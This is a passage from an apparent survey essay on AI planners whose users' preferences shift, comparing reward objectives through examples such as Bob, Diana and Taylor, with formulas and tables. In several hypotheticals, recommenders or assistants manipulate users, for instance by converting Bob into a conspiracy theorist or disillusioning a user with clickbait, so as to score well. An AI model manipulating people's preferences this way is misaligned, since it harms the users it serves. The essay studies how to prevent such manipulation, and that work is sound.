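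Krister Bykvist's theory in *Prudence for Changing Selves* is a direct rival to Pettigrew's. It counts only how a person would feel about each life while leading it. Pettigrew also leaves out the future self on the path not taken, but he counts the self who is now choosing, because she belongs to both futures. The two theories can therefore disagree. Pettigrew's character Cheragh is wondering whether to write a novel. Her literary standards will rise if she writes it, and she'll wish she had not bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she'll wish she had written it. Suppose she now scores the writing life at 10 and the other life at 4. After writing the novel she would score the writing life at 3, while if she never wrote it she would still score her life at 4. Bykvist compares the 3 with the 4, so on his theory she should not write. On Pettigrew's theory with two selves,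 she should write if her present self has more than a seventh of the weight. A defender of Bykvist could reply that she is enthusiastic now without ever having lived with the finished book.

Arif Ahmed has criticised Parfit's use of connectedness to discount the future. The dispute is about whether people who discount this way can be exploited, for instance by someone who trades with one self after another. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not make a person irrational.

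### One authoritative standpoint

Privileged reward dispenses with weights and scores every step by one parameterisation, θ*, that someone has singled out as correct:

$$U_{PR}(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

If we privilege θ_natural for Bob, the system leaves him alone even when he is already a conspiracy theorist, whereas the initial-reward objective would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with privileging one set of preferences, θ*, when somebody has chosen it well. But the plan may leave the person with preferences that differ from θ*. For example, if we privilege Derek's ambition, the assistant makes him a poet and he hates it.

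Philosophers have tried to say in general terms which standpoint deserves this authority. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that we should evaluate things as an ideal observer would, one who is omniscient and can imagine everything vividly. Richard Brandt's observer, from 1959, is closer to a human being, someone fully informed, imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aiming at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He meant humanity's shared wishes, but the idea also applies to one person.

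These descriptions leave room for dispute even in simple cases. Diana is calmer on her couch than in the middle of a workout, yet many people would trust her opinion of exercise more during the workout. A fully informed person also wants different things from the rest of us. She has no use for a map, so a planner that copied her preferences would never give anyone directions. We can avoid that by asking what she would want for her actual, uninformed self, but then the answer depends on how much she would respect that self's wishes.

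A more modest approach starts with the person's actual preferences and corrects for ignorance and bias. Some researchers model a person who eats a doughnut after saying he wouldn't want one. They treat the lapse as temptation rather than evidence of what he really prefers, but he may have changed his mind. Other researchers have shown that a learner cannot in general work out both a person's preferences and his biases from his behaviour alone. Different combinations of the two produce the same behaviour, so someone has to assume which choices count as errors.

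Carroll and colleagues conclude that a planner could find a "true reward function" in only two ways. It could correct people's flawed feedback, which would require a nearly perfect model of their flaws, or it could put people in conditions where their feedback was flawless, which nobody knows how to do. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that such a function exists.

### Why Bob's numbers cannot settle Diana's case

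We might still hope for a general rule that picks out the right standpoint from a person's reward functions and the way they change. Carroll and colleagues use Diana and her AI personal trainer to argue against this. Their argument has three steps:

1. Bob's problem and Diana's have the same scores and transitions, and only the labels differ.
2. A rule that uses only the scores and transitions must therefore treat the two problems alike.
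3. If the right thing is to leave Bob alone but to nudge Diana, any such rule gets one of them wrong.

Initial, final and real-time reward all treat Bob and Diana alike, as the argument implies. Column weights that depend only on a self's position also treat them alike.

The third step relies on a judgement that Carroll and colleagues adopt for the sake of argument. They see a case that the energised Diana better represents her "higher self", but they worry that nudging her would be paternalistic. Their table of verdicts lists leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. A reader who would leave both people alone faces no conflict here, but the argument needs only one pair of cases that produces the conflict, and such a reader probably approves of some other change with the same structure, such as a music teacher's success with a pupil who at first hated to practise.

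Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single problem that starts at random with either Bob or Diana, and claim that every U(ξ) must go wrong in one of the two cases. This claim is too strong, because a trajectory records which person the planner is dealing with. U could score Bob's steps by θ_natural and Diana's by θ_energised, and both would get the treatment that Carroll and colleagues assume is right. The argument does rule out a generic objective, one that would work equally well if we changed all the labels. The special-purpose objective works because its designer had already decided whose standpoint should count in each case.

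### Whether the model leaves out the relevant facts

An obvious objection is that Bob and Diana differ in ways the model omits. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on incomplete descriptions, but answer that designers cannot in practice record everything relevant or get people to express it all in their scores. They add that without a common scale across people and times, even perfectly accurate reward functions could contain the same numbers for Bob and Diana.

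One way to test the reply is to add a fact and see whether it separates the cases. Whether the person's beliefs are true may separate some cases but not others. Carroll and colleagues mention the possibility of scoring every step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. If Bob values the videos only because he believes them, he would no longer score them at 100, while Diana may still be enthusiastic about exercise. But suppose the system instead shows Bob a slot-machine game, which he despises at first and then comes to love without ever misjudging the odds. His scores can be the same as before, and many people who objected to the conspiracy videos would object to this too.

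These two cases differ in that Diana hired a trainer, while Bob never asked for the game. But a rule that allowed only changes people had asked for would condemn the music teacher if the pupil's parents had signed her up for lessons. Pettigrew's connectedness might help instead, since an energised Diana keeps nearly all her other values and a convert to conspiracy theories may not. But connectedness might not rule out a man's becoming devoted to a slot machine, since he could otherwise stay much the same.

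The reply is right in principle. Two cases that are alike in every relevant respect deserve the same verdict, so a complete enough model could not produce this kind of conflict. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a good objective that uses richer information than rewards and transitions. But adding a fact to the model doesn't determine how that fact should affect the verdict. If we add Diana's consent to the state and all her scores stay the same, the objective still needs a clause that gives the energised Diana authority because she consented.

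A designer can write such clauses by hand for a personal trainer. This is harder for a social media recommender, because almost anything it shows may move people towards or away from a hobby, a holiday destination or a political party. Carroll and colleagues think it will often be prohibitively difficult to design one objective that handles all these changes acceptably.

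## Objectives that limit how far a plan may change preferences

A designer who can't say whether the earlier or the later Bob should decide might aim more cautiously for a system that doesn't change people's preferences, or changes them only in ways that no standpoint opposes. Carroll and colleagues examine three such objectives. All three use the inaction policy, π_noop, to determine how the person's preferences would have developed without the system. The table gives the best plan under each objective for Bob (starting as his ordinary self), Derek the reluctant poet, and the recommender that can show news or clickbait, with news counted as inaction.

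| Objective | Bob | Derek | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | leave him alone | make him a poet | clickbait at every step |
| Constrained real-time reward | leave him alone | leave him alone | news at every step |
| ParetoUD | leave him alone | leave him alone | news at every step |

### Scoring by the preferences the person would have had

Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing:

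$$U_{NS}(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{noop})\,R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a woman who loves sailing has a 30 per cent chance of losing interest by step 20 without the planner's influence. The standpoint of someone who has lost interest then gets 30 per cent of the weight at step 20, whatever the planner has done to her by then. This objective lets a person's standards develop over time, which initial reward does not. The planner also can't gain by making her easier to please, as it could under real-time reward, because it can't affect the weights.

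If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, inaction would return him to θ_natural after one step. The first step is therefore scored by his conspiracy-theorist preferences and the rest by his ordinary ones. The best plan shows him one more video and then leaves him alone, which is a clear improvement on initial reward. But if the system replans at every step, it also restarts the baseline while Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, so it shows him another video every evening and he never recovers.

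Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so here natural-shifts reward is the same as initial reward. The assistant makes him a poet, and every step he now hates still scores well by his old ambition. The recommender makes a similar mistake. Its user would have kept trusting it if it had done nothing, and a trusting user prefers clickbait, so it shows her clickbait throughout and scores it as if she still trusted the recommender, though she no longer does.

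### Planning as if the person's mind would not change

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a closely related method. It divides the state into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example of the delicate part, since there may be no defensible ranking of the beliefs a system could give her.

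Their method draws on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from the system's action through parts of the world to the reward. A system can have an incentive to control some variable only if a path runs from the action through that variable to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues cut the paths that run from the action to the delicate state. To evaluate an action a, the planner works out the return it would get if it took a while Z followed the course it would have taken under a default action, ā:

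$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

Here π is the policy the planner expects to follow afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues group this with natural-shifts reward, but the two can differ. A planner using natural-shifts reward predicts what will actually happen and changes only which preferences are used to score it. The path-specific planner also predicts events as if Z would take its default course. Suppose the designers have included Derek's motivation in Z, and the assistant can get him to write only by changing that motivation. The path-specific planner then predicts that encouragement will achieve nothing, so it has no reason to encourage him. If the assistant could instead enrol him in a poetry course regardless of his motivation, the planner would predict that Derek would be ambitious and enjoy the course, so it would sign him up.

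A system with no incentive to change a delicate state may still change it as a side effect, so the method is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable in this sense. The clickbait user's trust is not, because the recommender destroys it as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues add that a simulated recommender in the 2022 paper itself lacks this stability.

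The method also requires the designer to know a lot. Experiments alone cannot identify the path-specific effects that the planner needs, except for effects within a single step. A company can observe what happens to users who get the default and to users who get something else, but not what would happen to a user who gets something else while her preferences develop as they would have under the default. It therefore has to rely on a causal model.

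### Forbidding any change

Constrained real-time reward rules out side effects as well. It maximises ordinary real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the course of the person's preferences as it would have been:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U_{RT}(\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi)=P(\xi^{\theta}\mid\pi_{noop})$$

where ξ^θ is the sequence of parameterisations, extended here to θ_H so that clickbait on the last step counts as a change.

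The planner can still do useful things. If Bob's service could remove the adverts, and he scored an evening without them at 12 instead of 10, it would remove them. But if ad-free evenings kept him online longer and raised his chance of coming across conspiracy theories from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, the two distributions would no longer be equal, and the adverts would have to stay. They would also have to stay if removing them lowered the chance. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective.

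Unlike real-time reward, natural-shifts reward and the constrained objective rank plans the same way if a constant is added to all the scores from one standpoint, because no permitted plan changes how much weight each standpoint gets. Both still need a common unit when a person's preferences would have changed naturally, because they add gains from one standpoint to losses from another.

### Plans that every standpoint accepts

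Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is sometimes the main thing a system has to offer, as with a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Their third objective allows influence if every reachable standpoint ranks the plan at least as high as inaction. They call such a policy unambiguously desirable. If V_θ(π) is the expected total for policy π when θ scores every step, the condition is:

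$$V_{\theta}(\pi)\ \ge\ V_{\theta}(\pi_{noop})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

Inaction always passes this test, so the set of policies that pass is never empty. ParetoUD then picks an undominated policy from this set, meaning that no other policy in the set is better from one standpoint and at least as good from all the others. ParetoUD compares policies separately on each standpoint's scale, so the scales don't need a common zero or a common unit.

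Bob's ordinary self scores every video below inaction, so the system leaves him alone. Derek's unhappy self does the same for poetry. To show the objective permitting influence, Carroll and colleagues use Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career. With invented numbers and one step, Taylor's scores might be:

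| Taylor's standpoint | Stay stuck | Cook | Teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undecided | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. But they agree that either career is better than staying stuck, so ParetoUD allows the system to persuade Taylor to take up either. Because ParetoUD gives no reason to choose one over the other, Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily. They suggest that rules from social choice theory might divide the gains among the selves more fairly.

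Now suppose the system could also talk Taylor into joining a commune whose members despise paid work:

| Taylor's standpoint | Stay stuck | Cook | Teacher | Commune |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Undecided | 0 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
| Cook | 0 | 8 | 3 | −10 |
| Teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 | −10 |
| Commune member | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Both careers now fail the test because the commune member scores each of them one point below staying stuck. The commune fails from the other three standpoints, and choosing at random among the options doesn't help, so inaction is the only option left.

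Nobody has joined the commune, and ParetoUD would never allow the system to send Taylor there. The commune member has a veto only because the system could lead Taylor to adopt that standpoint. Making a system more persuasive can therefore reduce what ParetoUD allows it to do. The designer could leave the commune member out of Θ, but would need a reason to disregard that standpoint, and ParetoUD was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is probably too conservative for most practical uses. They add that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

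ParetoUD can also allow too much. Pettigrew's unhappy parent prefers adopting to remaining child-free from every standpoint, so ParetoUD requires the nudge. It forbids nudging the happy parent because that parent is reluctant beforehand. With the weights used earlier, Pettigrew's test gives the opposite answer in both cases. His test needs a common scale. ParetoUD doesn't have one, so it can't account for how much worse the unhappy parent's life becomes.

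One of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows the same weakness. A man who drinks too little water ranks drinking two units above drinking one in every frame of mind, so ParetoUD has the assistant make him anxious about dehydration. The anxiety lowers all the scores he gives in his new frame of mind but doesn't change how he ranks the options in it. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

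### What counts as doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues chose news as the recommender's baseline because they expect a service that ranks content by users' votes to show it by default. But a company whose existing feed is full of clickbait might use that feed as its baseline. Suppose that clickbait permanently disillusions the user, who from then on prefers news, and that the service runs for at least two steps. The best plans are then:

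| Objective | Baseline is news | Baseline is clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | clickbait at every step | clickbait once, then news |
| Constrained real-time reward | news at every step | clickbait once, then news |
| ParetoUD | news at every step | clickbait at every step |

The two objectives that protected the user under the first baseline guarantee the harm when the baseline is clickbait. The constrained planner has to disillusion her, because that would have happened anyway. ParetoUD does worse still, because it rules out any departure from clickbait if a trusting user prefers clickbait at every step, as she does here.

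A teacher's inaction is no easier to define. It could mean that she stays silent, reads from the standard textbook or leaves the class to a colleague, or that the pupils have no school at all. Every successful lesson counts as influence if the comparison is with silence, and the constrained objective would forbid it, but only what is distinctive about her teaching counts if the comparison is with a colleague's lessons.

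Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a looser limit called bounded influence. It restricts how far a system may diverge from a baseline policy, with a cap on each step and a budget for the whole interaction. For an educational system, the baseline could be a human tutor. This is more practical than demanding no difference, and the overall budget prevents a system from converting someone through a long series of permitted small steps. But Bob's and Diana's preferences change in the same way, so if the budget measures only how much preferences change, one small enough to protect Bob will also keep Diana on the couch.

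Even if everyone agreed on a baseline, it would be unclear why preference changes that happen without the system deserve special respect. Suppose Bob's brother-in-law is about to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system could prevent this by showing Bob a good documentary. All three objectives protect the brother-in-law's influence from the system's. Natural-shifts reward scores most of the plan by the preferences of the conspiracy theorist Bob would have become. The constrained objective forbids the documentary because it would change the course of Bob's preferences. ParetoUD lets the future conspiracy theorist veto it.

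Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the natural course may be a poor one, and that a planner following their first two objectives gives up on improving it. Kanwal and Tran doubt that anyone's preferences have a natural course, free of outside influence. They cite research on how tools, media, institutions and other people shape what people want. Even asking someone about her preferences can alter them. In one experiment, people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the figures were equivalent. A planner that surveys people to find the baseline may therefore change it.

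The baseline still has one modest justification, which is that a company is responsible for what its system does to Bob in a way that it isn't for what his brother-in-law does. This may be a good reason for the company to be careful, but it doesn't show that Bob's life is better judged by the preferences he would have had without the system.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Another approach is to judge a change by how it came about rather than by its size. Nora Ammann, a researcher in AI safety, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that some changes of value are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The constrained objective guards only against causing illegitimate changes, by forbidding the system to cause any change at all. Initial reward can prevent legitimate changes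 by locking people into the values they started with.

Ammann uses "legitimacy" to describe the process by which values change, not the merits of the new values. Her examples are people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he can't yet hear something in the music, and spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts. Another joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far each person directs the process and can slow, stop or reverse it. She regards a third case, in which someone picks up the taste from a recommender's videos, as ambiguous. She presents the criterion as a starting point.

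This would help with Diana, who hired her trainer and can presumably dismiss it. But people sometimes have good reasons to give up the power to turn back. Someone entering treatment for an addiction may ask the staff not to let her leave during the first week, because she expects to change her mind. If the treatment succeeds, it would be odd to call her new preferences illegitimate. The criterion would have to count control she exercised before the process as well as during it, and specify how much earlier control can make up for a lack of control later.

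*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, sets out criteria for deciding whether an AI has distorted a user's values. Genuine moral learning doesn't count as distortion, even if the user's position changes, provided she reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents her own values. Helping her express values she already held doesn't count either. These criteria are sensible for someone reading a transcript, but they rely partly on how the user feels about her new values, and Bob the conspiracy theorist might feel that his represent him perfectly. Anyone applying them must therefore rely mostly on the requirement of thoughtful reflection, and a short conversation may contain little evidence of it.

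Systems that learn from people's moral judgements over time raise a related difficulty, because the designer has to know why someone's answers changed to decide how to treat them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that a gradual shift may mean that she has worked out what she thinks, in which case the designer should give her later answers more weight. If her answers merely fluctuate, methods that tolerate noise are more suitable.

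A planner could take such reasons into account only if its model recorded them. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals to a person's identity and values. A designer could use these layers to allow larger changes in what Diana feels like doing tonight than in what she values. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in the reward function. Bob could then say how much he objects to being converted, separately from how much he dislikes the videos. But he might give his conversion a high score once converted, and the designer would still have to choose between his scores from before and after.

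## Whether a plan survives the change of preferences

Suppose the designers of Bob's video service have chosen an objective and the system has computed the best plan for it. Halfway through the plan, Bob's preferences may have changed. A plan is dynamically consistent if it ranks best at the start and still ranks best when its later steps arrive. The later ranking could use the system's original objective or Bob's preferences at that time, and a plan can still be best under the original objective when it is no longer best under Bob's new preferences. Economists first studied people who plan for themselves and have no separate system to hold them to the plan.

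### Naive and sophisticated planners

Someone may prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, yet prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow. If she plans to wait for the £110, she will change her mind after 30 days. Robert Strotz studied such reversals in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). If people discount rewards only by how far off they are, their plans stay consistent only when each extra day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) also covers agents whose discounting changes with age, and identifies which discount functions keep plans consistent.

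*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) summarises two responses that Strotz described for people who know they will change their minds. They can commit themselves at the start, or they can choose the best plan they will actually follow. In *Consistent Planning* (1968), Robert Pollak corrected part of Strotz's solution and contrasted the "sophisticated" planner, who takes the second approach, with a "naive" one, who doesn't foresee the change.

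In Strotz's problem, preferences reverse because time passes. Peter Hammond (1976) extended the analysis to tastes that depend on what the person does. His example is a potential addict who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but will not want to stop once he has started.

A milder case has the same structure. A student has three evenings before an exam, and each evening she can study or play a video game. Playing once makes her keen on the game for the rest of the week. Her scores are:

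| Her standpoint | Game on the first evening | Game on a later evening | Study on any evening |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before she has played | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Once she is keen | 8 | 8 | 4 |

By her original preferences, the best plan is to play once and then study twice, for a total of 14. If she is naive, she starts this plan, but on the second evening she is keen, prefers the game by 8 to 4, and plays again. She does the same on the third. If she is sophisticated, she works backwards and sees that playing once will lead to playing on all three evenings. By her original preferences, that totals 6, while three evenings of study total 12, so she never starts. If she can commit herself, she plays on the first evening after arranging for a neighbour to take the console away the next morning. Suppose this arrangement lowers her total by 1 point.

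| Planner | What she does | Total by her original preferences | Total by her keen preferences |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Naive | game, game, game | 6 | 24 |
| Sophisticated | study, study, study | 12 | 12 |
| Committed | game, study, study | 13 | 15 |

A system that learns from the sophisticated student's choices might conclude that she dislikes the game because she never plays it, when in fact she would enjoy one evening of it more than studying. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) therefore has the learner infer whether a person is naive or sophisticated along with what she wants. The naive student's behaviour is also ambiguous. She spends three evenings on the game because she abandons her plan, but a planner who maximised real-time reward would choose the same three evenings from the outset, since they score 6, 8 and 8 by her preferences at the time.

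### Ulysses and resolute choice

The usual example of precommitment is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto the rocks. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released.

Ulysses's case is easier than the Russian nobleman's because he wants to join the Sirens only while he can hear them. Both before and after passing the island, he approves of the plan to tie him up. The nobleman's change of heart may be permanent, in which case he will never be grateful to his wife for holding him to his word. Ulysses's plan also has a flaw, because the ropes and his orders to the crew would have kept him tied up even if he had an excellent reason to want to be free, such as a fire on the ship.

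In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended a third response, which he called resolute choice. The resolute student plays once and then studies because that was her plan. Nobody has to take the console away, so she avoids the burden of that arrangement and scores 14 by her original preferences. McClennen argued that sophisticated planners do worse by their own standards than resolute ones. In this example, the sophisticated plan does worse by both her original and her keen preferences. By her keen preferences, it scores 12, while the resolute plan scores 16.

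The obvious objection is that by the second evening she has already had her game, and by her present preferences she does better to play again than to stick to the plan. McClennen's reply depends on her treating the plan itself as a reason to act. That may be realistic for two evenings of study, but less so for someone whose values have changed so much that she no longer sees any point in the plan.

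### What the planner has to store

An AI system that plans for someone else has no reason to abandon its plan when that person's preferences change, provided its designers give it one objective and enough memory to apply it. It therefore doesn't need to bind itself in advance or rely on resolve to keep to the plan. How much memory it needs depends on the objective.

For real-time reward, the planner needs only the current state s, the current θ and the number of steps left. Let V_t(s, θ) be the highest expected total still available at step t, and let V_H be 0. Then

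$$V_t(s,\theta)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s',\theta')\big]$$

This is a Bellman equation, which breaks a long plan into the reward for the next step and the value of the best continuation. The earlier table of Bob's best actions under real-time reward came from working backwards in this way. What happened earlier doesn't matter, because the score for each earlier step is already final.

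Under initial reward, the planner must also store θ₀, since that is the standpoint from which it scores every step:

$$V_t(s,\theta;\theta_0)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_0}(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s',\theta';\theta_0)\big]$$

The plan still depends on the person's current preferences, θ, because they help predict what she will do next. The exception is when her preferences have no effect on the outside world.

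Final reward takes more work because nobody knows yet who the judge will be. At step t, the planner can calculate how each possible judge ϑ would score the steps so far:

$$C_t(\vartheta)=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}R_\vartheta(s_i,a_i,s_{i+1})$$

If the person ends up with parameterisation θ_H, her final reward is C_t(θ_H) plus her scores for the remaining steps. Different actions may lead to different judges, so the planner needs the running total for every θ in which she could still end up. It adds each judge's score for the new step to that judge's total, and at the end it collects the total belonging to the actual judge:

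$$V_t(s,\theta,C)=\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',\theta',C')\big],\quad C'(\vartheta)=C(\vartheta)+R_\vartheta(s,a,s'),\quad V_H(s,\theta,C)=C(\theta)$$

Bob's case shows why the totals matter. After ten steps of leaving him alone, the system converts him only if at least thirteen steps remain, as we saw under final reward. If it had just met him, it would convert him however few steps remained. His frame of mind and the number of steps left can be the same in both situations, so a planner without the running totals couldn't tell them apart.

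Only differences between the totals affect the decision, so one number is enough for Bob's two frames of mind. The same reasoning gives the requirements for other objectives:

| Objective | What the planner stores besides s, θ and the steps left |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | nothing |
| Privileged reward | nothing, because θ* never changes |
| Initial reward | θ₀ |
| Final reward | a running total for each θ |
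| Weighted average of a person's selves | a running total for each θ, and the weight each θ has received so far |
| Judgement of how a whole life fits together | possibly the full history |

### Turning any objective into an ordinary MDP

Storing the full history always works. Theorem 2 of Carroll and colleagues says that for any utility function U(ξ) in a DR-MDP, there is an ordinary MDP in which exactly the same policies are optimal. To build it, they use the device mentioned earlier, which puts the history in the state and all the reward on the last step. (For final reward, the record must run on to θ_H.)

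This can require tracking many cases. Ten steps with two possible actions at each give Bob 1,024 possible histories, whereas his running totals depend only on the number of times the system has influenced him, which has eleven possible values. But the theorem shows that no objective is ruled out merely because it depends on earlier events.

It also shows why we can't use dynamic consistency to choose an objective. The construction works for any U, even one that gives the highest score to whatever Derek hated most, and the best plan in the resulting MDP remains best by that MDP's own reward at every later step.

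The theorem doesn't guarantee a Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the latest step as originally described. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out when such a reward exists. They start from preferences over histories and lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, each history has a utility u, and the reward for a new step can be defined as the amount by which that step raises u. That reward may depend on everything that came before. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference.

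Suppose a coin flip will decide which of two histories, h₁ or h₂, happens, and before the flip someone adds an extra opening step to one of them. Without discounting, the fifth axiom requires you not to care which history gets the step, however much you prefer one history to the other. The axiom holds if the step is worth the same in front of either.

Final reward violates the axiom. Suppose h₁ ends with Bob as his ordinary self, h₂ ends with him as a conspiracy theorist, and we add a step before each in which the system leaves him alone. The step adds 10 points to h₁ and takes 100 from h₂, so its value depends heavily on which history follows it. Discounting doesn't help, because the comparison among histories that end with the same Bob already requires the discount factor to be 1. Under real-time reward, the step has the same value before either history.

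*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no Markov reward. In one example that Bowling and colleagues discuss, there are two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. It doesn't matter which action goes with which state, so two policies are acceptable. Suppose the agent visits the states equally often and a reward makes both of these policies optimal. Then the two policies that repeat one action must, on average, be as good as the acceptable ones, so at least one of them is optimal too. The right action in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, much as what the resolute student should do this evening depends on what she has already done.

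### Combining patience with impatience

Inconsistency can also arise from combining two goals that are each perfectly consistent. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent who cares about work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. For each day of delay, the agent multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. The agent adds the two values together:

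| Plan | Value today |
|---|---:|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Today the agent weights tomorrow's play by 0.5 and tomorrow's work by 0.9. When tomorrow comes, it gives both a weight of 1, so play matters more relative to work than it did in the plan. Pitis proves that this problem is general. Under some technical conditions, if goals may have different discount factors, no way of combining them over the original states can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, be dynamically consistent, and be indifferent whenever every goal is indifferent. If the discount factors are equal, the conflict disappears.

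To repair this, the agent keeps one extra number for each goal, a weight that it multiplies by that goal's discount factor after each day. On the second day, working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works.

But under the repair, the first day's priorities continue to determine the agent's choices. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of its original level, even if the agent has come to value play more. Pitis regards this as a strong reason not to choose a long plan by dynamic consistency alone, because people shouldn't be bound by their ancestors' preferences.

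His compromise, historical discounting, blends the weights carried over from the past with those of the current moment, and a parameter η sets the share of the past. In his numerical test, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, at most once every ten steps. With η = 1 it plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. With η = 0.9 it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.105 by the same preferences. This is about 3 per cent less, but the agent eventually acts on its later preferences.

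The first self loses little by letting someone else decide the distant future because it discounts that future heavily. The sums used so far for Bob have no discounting, so his ordinary self minds a video in the fiftieth step as much as one tonight and could lose far more from a similar compromise.

### Planning for scores that don't add up

Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with a closely related problem. Each step produces a list of rewards, one per objective, and a utility function turns the list into a single score. If we treat each standpoint θ as an objective, initial reward is the simple case in which one objective has all the weight. *AETDICE* (2026) explains that with fixed weights the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Final reward does not reduce in this way, because it adds up each standpoint's scores separately and only then picks one of the totals.

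When the utility function is not a weighted sum, it matters when the planner applies it. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, use the example of three employees who work with toxic substances. Harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled employee receives a dose of 17.5 from a day at the most toxic task, so a planner that scores only single days could assign it to her every day. After 30 days her total would be 525, well above the monthly threshold. A planner that scores only the month could allow a dangerous dose on one day. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer has to consider exposure over a day, a month and many months, and that existing methods generally work on only one timescale.

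Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out a practical drawback of running totals, which is that the agent must still receive rewards after deployment. In their example, one of two objectives gets 4 points at random, and the agent then chooses which objective gets another 4. The score is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that knows which objective got the first 4 can give the next 4 to the other and always score 4. An agent that doesn't know will choose wrongly half the time and score 2 on average.

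So the agent must keep receiving rewards after training, only to keep its totals up to date. Where this is impossible, Vamplew and Foale suggest a learned model of the rewards. But such a model would record the first step's average reward, 2 points for each objective, which doesn't help the agent decide which objective should get the next 4. If the agent also has a safe option worth 3 points to each objective, it should take that instead. It will learn to do so only if its training accounts for the missing information.

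The difficulty is worse for a planner using final reward. Its running totals include the scores Bob would give under preferences he might develop but has never had. He can't report these scores as the service runs, so the system has to rely entirely on its model of them.

Consistency has computational benefits when the score is agreed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compares agents playing Atari video games. In 33 of 50 games, its time-consistent agent did better than an inconsistent agent that was also told the time step. The average improvement was 15.73 per cent, with three runs per game. No player's values change in these games, so the result concerns how well an agent pursues a given score and doesn't settle whose score it should pursue.

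### Replanning by current preferences

A system could avoid the first self's control by making a new plan at every step and scoring it by the preferences the person has then. At step k, it would maximise

$$\sum_{t=k}^{H-1}R_{\theta_k}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

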